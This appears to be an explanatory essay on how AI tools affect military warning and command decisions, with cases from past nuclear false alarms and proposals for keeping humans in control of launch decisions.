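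In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior US defence official says that a system that gives officers a shared picture is fundamentally different from one through which they command forces. If a single screen shows both the alarm and a ready-made response, a commander has less reason to stop and ask what the alarm means before responding.

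### What the commander does not see

Commanders can choose only among the possibilities they see on screen. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that software often narrows these possibilities before the commander starts to weigh them.

A system might rank 1,000 reports from a border and show a commander only the top ten. One report mentions field hospitals. If it is among the ten but has a low score, a commander who trusts the score may ignore it, which is automation bias. If it ranks 11th, the commander never learns that it exists. Teaching commanders to be more sceptical would help only in the first case.

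People filtered reports long before AI, and a junior officer who summarises 1,000 of them on one page also leaves out nearly everything. But software applies the same ranking in every headquarters that uses it, so a single blind spot can affect all of them, and an adversary can learn to exploit it. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras missed a man leaving by a side exit with his head lowered. The system had ranked that camera lower because it had more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the man by his walk. This is a single anecdote, but it shows the value of keeping data that the software filters out.

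Rules about data can also hide evidence. NATO's version of Maven can keep an image out of the targeting process if the country that supplied it has tagged it "not for targeting". This is more reliable than trusting every officer to remember the supplier's conditions. However, if the image shows a playground beside a suspected barracks, the people choosing targets may need to see it. A notice that a restricted image exists would let them ask someone with access.

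Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must display competing explanations, alternatives or uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He would also hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and make it as easy to question a recommendation as to approve it. These steps take time and staff, and Talbert accepts that some would be impractical in missile defence.

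A headquarters could also check a random sample of the reports the software left out. If 20 of the 990 hidden reports matter, an officer who reads 20 of the 990 at random has a 34 per cent chance of finding at least one that matters. If the officer does this every day and conditions stay the same, the chance rises to about 94 per cent over a week. A week is too long to wait for a missile alarm, but it is fast enough for most strategic warnings.

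### Earlier warning and time to think

Advocates argue that earlier warning gives leaders more time to think. The basic arithmetic supports them:

time to think = time until the attack − time needed to respond

If an army needs seven days to mobilise, a warning 10 days before an attack leaves the commander three days to decide, and a warning 20 days before leaves 13. If analysts need two days to turn reports into a warning and software needs an hour, using the software gives the commander almost two more days.

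Leaders may not get to use this time. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (June 2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that AI speeds up detection much more than interpretation. Software can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders must still judge the adversary's intentions, consult allies and consider how others will see their response. They often feel pressure to act before they have finished, because taking a precaution requires less certainty than reaching a conclusion.

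The precaution can then hasten the attack. Suppose the government in the example mobilises the day after the 20-day warning. The adversary takes this for preparation to attack and brings its own attack forward by ten days. The government had 13 days to think but used only one, and the war begins earlier than it would have without the warning.

Phua gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, which could have been a political signal, coercion or preparation for war. AI did not cause that uncertainty, and the commentary offers no measurements of how AI affects decision time. It does suggest four practical questions to ask before acting on a warning. Can others see the response? Can leaders reverse it? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow later options before they understand what is happening? The first three already separate some common responses:

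| Response | Visible to the adversary? | Easy to reverse? | Creates a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign more analysts to the border | No | Yes | No |
| Cancel leave for a few units | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Move a brigade to the border | Yes | Within days | To some extent |
| Publicly accuse the adversary of planning an attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Promise troops to an ally | Usually | No | Yes |

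A government could approve the first two in advance, so that officers can take them within minutes of an alarm, and require consultation before the others. Delay also has risks, because a visible deployment sometimes deters an attack. RSIS acknowledges this and does not recommend slowing every response.

A headquarters could test whether it has gained time to think by recording, for each serious warning, when the warning arrived, when the commander decided, and the latest moment at which a decision would still have worked. If warnings arrive two days earlier, commanders gain two days to think if they decide at the same point as before, but none if they also decide two days earlier. In promising to cut reaction times from hours to minutes, NATO counts all saved time as a benefit, whether or not commanders gain time to think.

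### Why leaders ignore good warnings

Sometimes a warning is early and correct, but nobody acts on it. Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion of June 1941 from his own spies and Britain. He doubted that Hitler would fight on two fronts, suspected the British of trying to draw him into the war, and feared that mobilising would provoke Germany. More reports of German troops would probably not have changed his mind, because he could explain them as pressure before a negotiation.

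In other cases the problem was a lack of authority or political will. In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, told headquarters in New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to kill Tutsis. He intended to seize the weapons, but headquarters refused permission, and the genocide began in April.

Believing a warning can also do harm. In January 2022, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of an imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. Russia invaded the next month, but his concern was still reasonable, since investors and families would have left whether or not the Russians came. A leader may also expect more blame for a damaging false alarm than for failing to act on one warning among many.

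AI could help leaders most in deciding whether to believe a warning. A system could display how often similar warnings had been right, which sources were independent, and which evidence does not fit the leader's preferred explanation. Software could also prepare several responses, with the drawbacks of each, so that a leader unwilling to mobilise has options other than inaction.

Software cannot supply the peacekeepers a mission lacks or make an election less important to a president. It may even make a warning easier to dismiss. An official who dislikes an assessment can ask a language model for ten reasons to doubt it and get a polished list in seconds. Before language models, the official could have asked a human assistant for the same list, but the assistant might have objected.

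### Three nuclear false alarms

Nuclear warning leaves the least time to decide. A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than 15. Officers need part of that time to confirm the attack and reach the president.

On 9 November 1979, screens at US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected no attack, and identified the false alarm within minutes.

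On 3 June 1980, screens at several US command posts showed incoming missiles. A faulty chip in communications equipment was putting twos in place of zeros in the missile count. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed in a way that did not fit a real attack, different command posts showed different figures, and the sensors detected no missiles. The fault returned three days later, while engineers were still looking for its cause.

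On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He reported the alarm as false, though he was not certain.

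The errors in 1979 and 1980 arose between working sensors and the screens, while the 1983 error came from a sensor. Each time, people caught the error by checking information from outside the faulty part of the system. Petrov also assumed that the United States would not begin with a small strike, which could have been wrong. His distrust of a new system helped him that night, but an officer who had watched a better system perform perfectly for ten years might not have shared it.

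### Proposals for AI in nuclear warning

US missile warning is already partly automated. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, November 2026), Rana Agahi describes several ways to add AI. Software could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into a clearer account of a possible attack. It could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or recognise unusual readings that come from a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use each object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks.

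The best case for these tools is that past false alarms had technical causes. But they would not have helped equally with all three:

| False alarm | Cause | Would the proposed tools have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Test data in the live system | Perhaps not, because the data was meant to look like an attack. A label marking it as a test would have been more useful |
| 1980 | Faulty chip | Yes, but a simple check for corrupted messages would have been enough |
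| 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Possibly, if the training data included similar reflections |

Reducing false alarms would be valuable, but it would not make the next alarm trustworthy. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system detects every attack but gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. The chance that an alarm is real is then about 0.1 per cent. If AI prevented 90 per cent of the false alarms, that chance would rise to only about 1 per cent.

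In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 1,000. The same improved system's alarm would then be right about 91 per cent of the time. That figure depends mostly on a political judgement of how likely an attack is. Nobody can measure that likelihood well, and an error in estimating it could outweigh any improvement in the sensors. Agahi likewise notes that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a genuine threat.

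Combining data can also remove the check that worked in the past. In 1979, officers could compare the attack on their screens with what the satellites and radars had detected. If software merges everything into one assessment, such as "attack 95 per cent likely", officers cannot see whether two sensors agree or an error in one has distorted the assessment. The display should therefore show each sensor's result separately, with a direct line to the crew operating that sensor.

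Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and speed up escalation. A display that includes every sensor, intelligence report and possible response could be as unhelpful as one that hides them. A short list of which independent sources confirm a reported attack, and which do not, would probably help more than either.

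These plans are not currently the Pentagon's main concern. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Work on protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack continued. But AI used for ordinary intelligence can affect a nuclear decision, since a president who receives a missile alarm will also want to know what the adversary has been doing in the preceding days.

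### Who may decide to launch

Several governments have promised to keep nuclear launch decisions with people. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step but say much work remains.

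These are political promises, which a later government can drop. Congress added a little legal backing in the defence act it passed in December 2024, which states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

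Congress considered broader rules in 2026. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on secure and accountable military AI. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that month to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In the autumn, the Center for American Progress still urged Congress to include such protections in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). By early December, there was no sign that they had become law.

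Even a strict ban on automated launch would allow AI to heavily influence the decision to launch. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack, estimates that eight minutes remain and lists three responses. The president chooses one and gives the order in person. A human has made the launch decision, as the promises require, but software has supplied the reason for it, the deadline and the options.

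In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams writes that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up. The American promise of human control in 2022 goes further than most because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the order, but an officer might still satisfy it by approving an AI assessment in 20 seconds.

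Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent fail-safe reviews to look for ways nuclear weapons could be used by accident or without authorization. The new reviews would also cover AI. They would need to include intelligence and communications systems not classed as nuclear, because a false report can start there. Reviewers could replay the 1979 test data through the current system to see whether it raises an alarm, and whether officers can still reach the sensor crews if the main display is wrong.

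Governments may resist such limits because automation can look useful to them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An adversary might doubt that a president would order retaliation, but not that a machine would carry it out. The same certainty would be disastrous after a false alarm, because no human could dismiss the warning as Petrov did.

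### CSET's advice to commanders

Many commanders already use software that shapes their decisions, though most will never handle a nuclear alarm. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) advises them to consider three things before relying on such software.

The first is scope, or what the system is for. AI tends to fail in settings that differ from its training data, so a tool trained on desert warfare may do badly in a northern forest. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can predict where a missile will land far more reliably than whether a general will fire it. More data will never fully settle what an enemy will do, and a commander who waits for certainty will decide too late.

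Commanders should also ask whether the data supports the system's conclusions, since data on war is scarce and often skewed by deception or uneven sensor coverage. CSET suggests that traditional intelligence work is sometimes more valuable than a model, because analysts can draw on a wider understanding of the situation.

CSET advises commanders to judge the person and the machine as one system. Language models can produce confident-sounding errors and made-up justifications for them, and stress can worsen people's biases. Organisations have biases too. If software seems to make decisions easy, a headquarters may cut the staff or time that good decisions need.

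CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their units may use a system, and change its settings as conditions change. A commander might allow a warning tool to request satellite images during a crisis but not to send alerts to allies. Operators should receive thorough training, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam. In April 2026, CSET's Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it was not yet a permanent programme, so its new permanent status could help.

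Units would also need regular certification, with performance data going to testers and data scientists. Because the Pentagon wants to deploy new commercial models quickly, certification would be more meaningful if a major update triggered a new test, even a short one.

CSET proposes giving each unit a responsible AI officer, similar to the safety officers who already handle accidents. This officer would teach others about the system, report problems to a higher authority and keep records of software faults and user mistakes. The officer would need some independence, because an officer whose commander wants a good record has a reason to report fewer problems.

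The records should include near misses, such as a false alert that an analyst caught in time, since these are more common than disasters and reveal the same faults. CNN's sources said errors like the false report about the Chinese ship had happened before. If units had recorded and shared those errors, someone might have checked the chatbot's claim before the military prepared to board.
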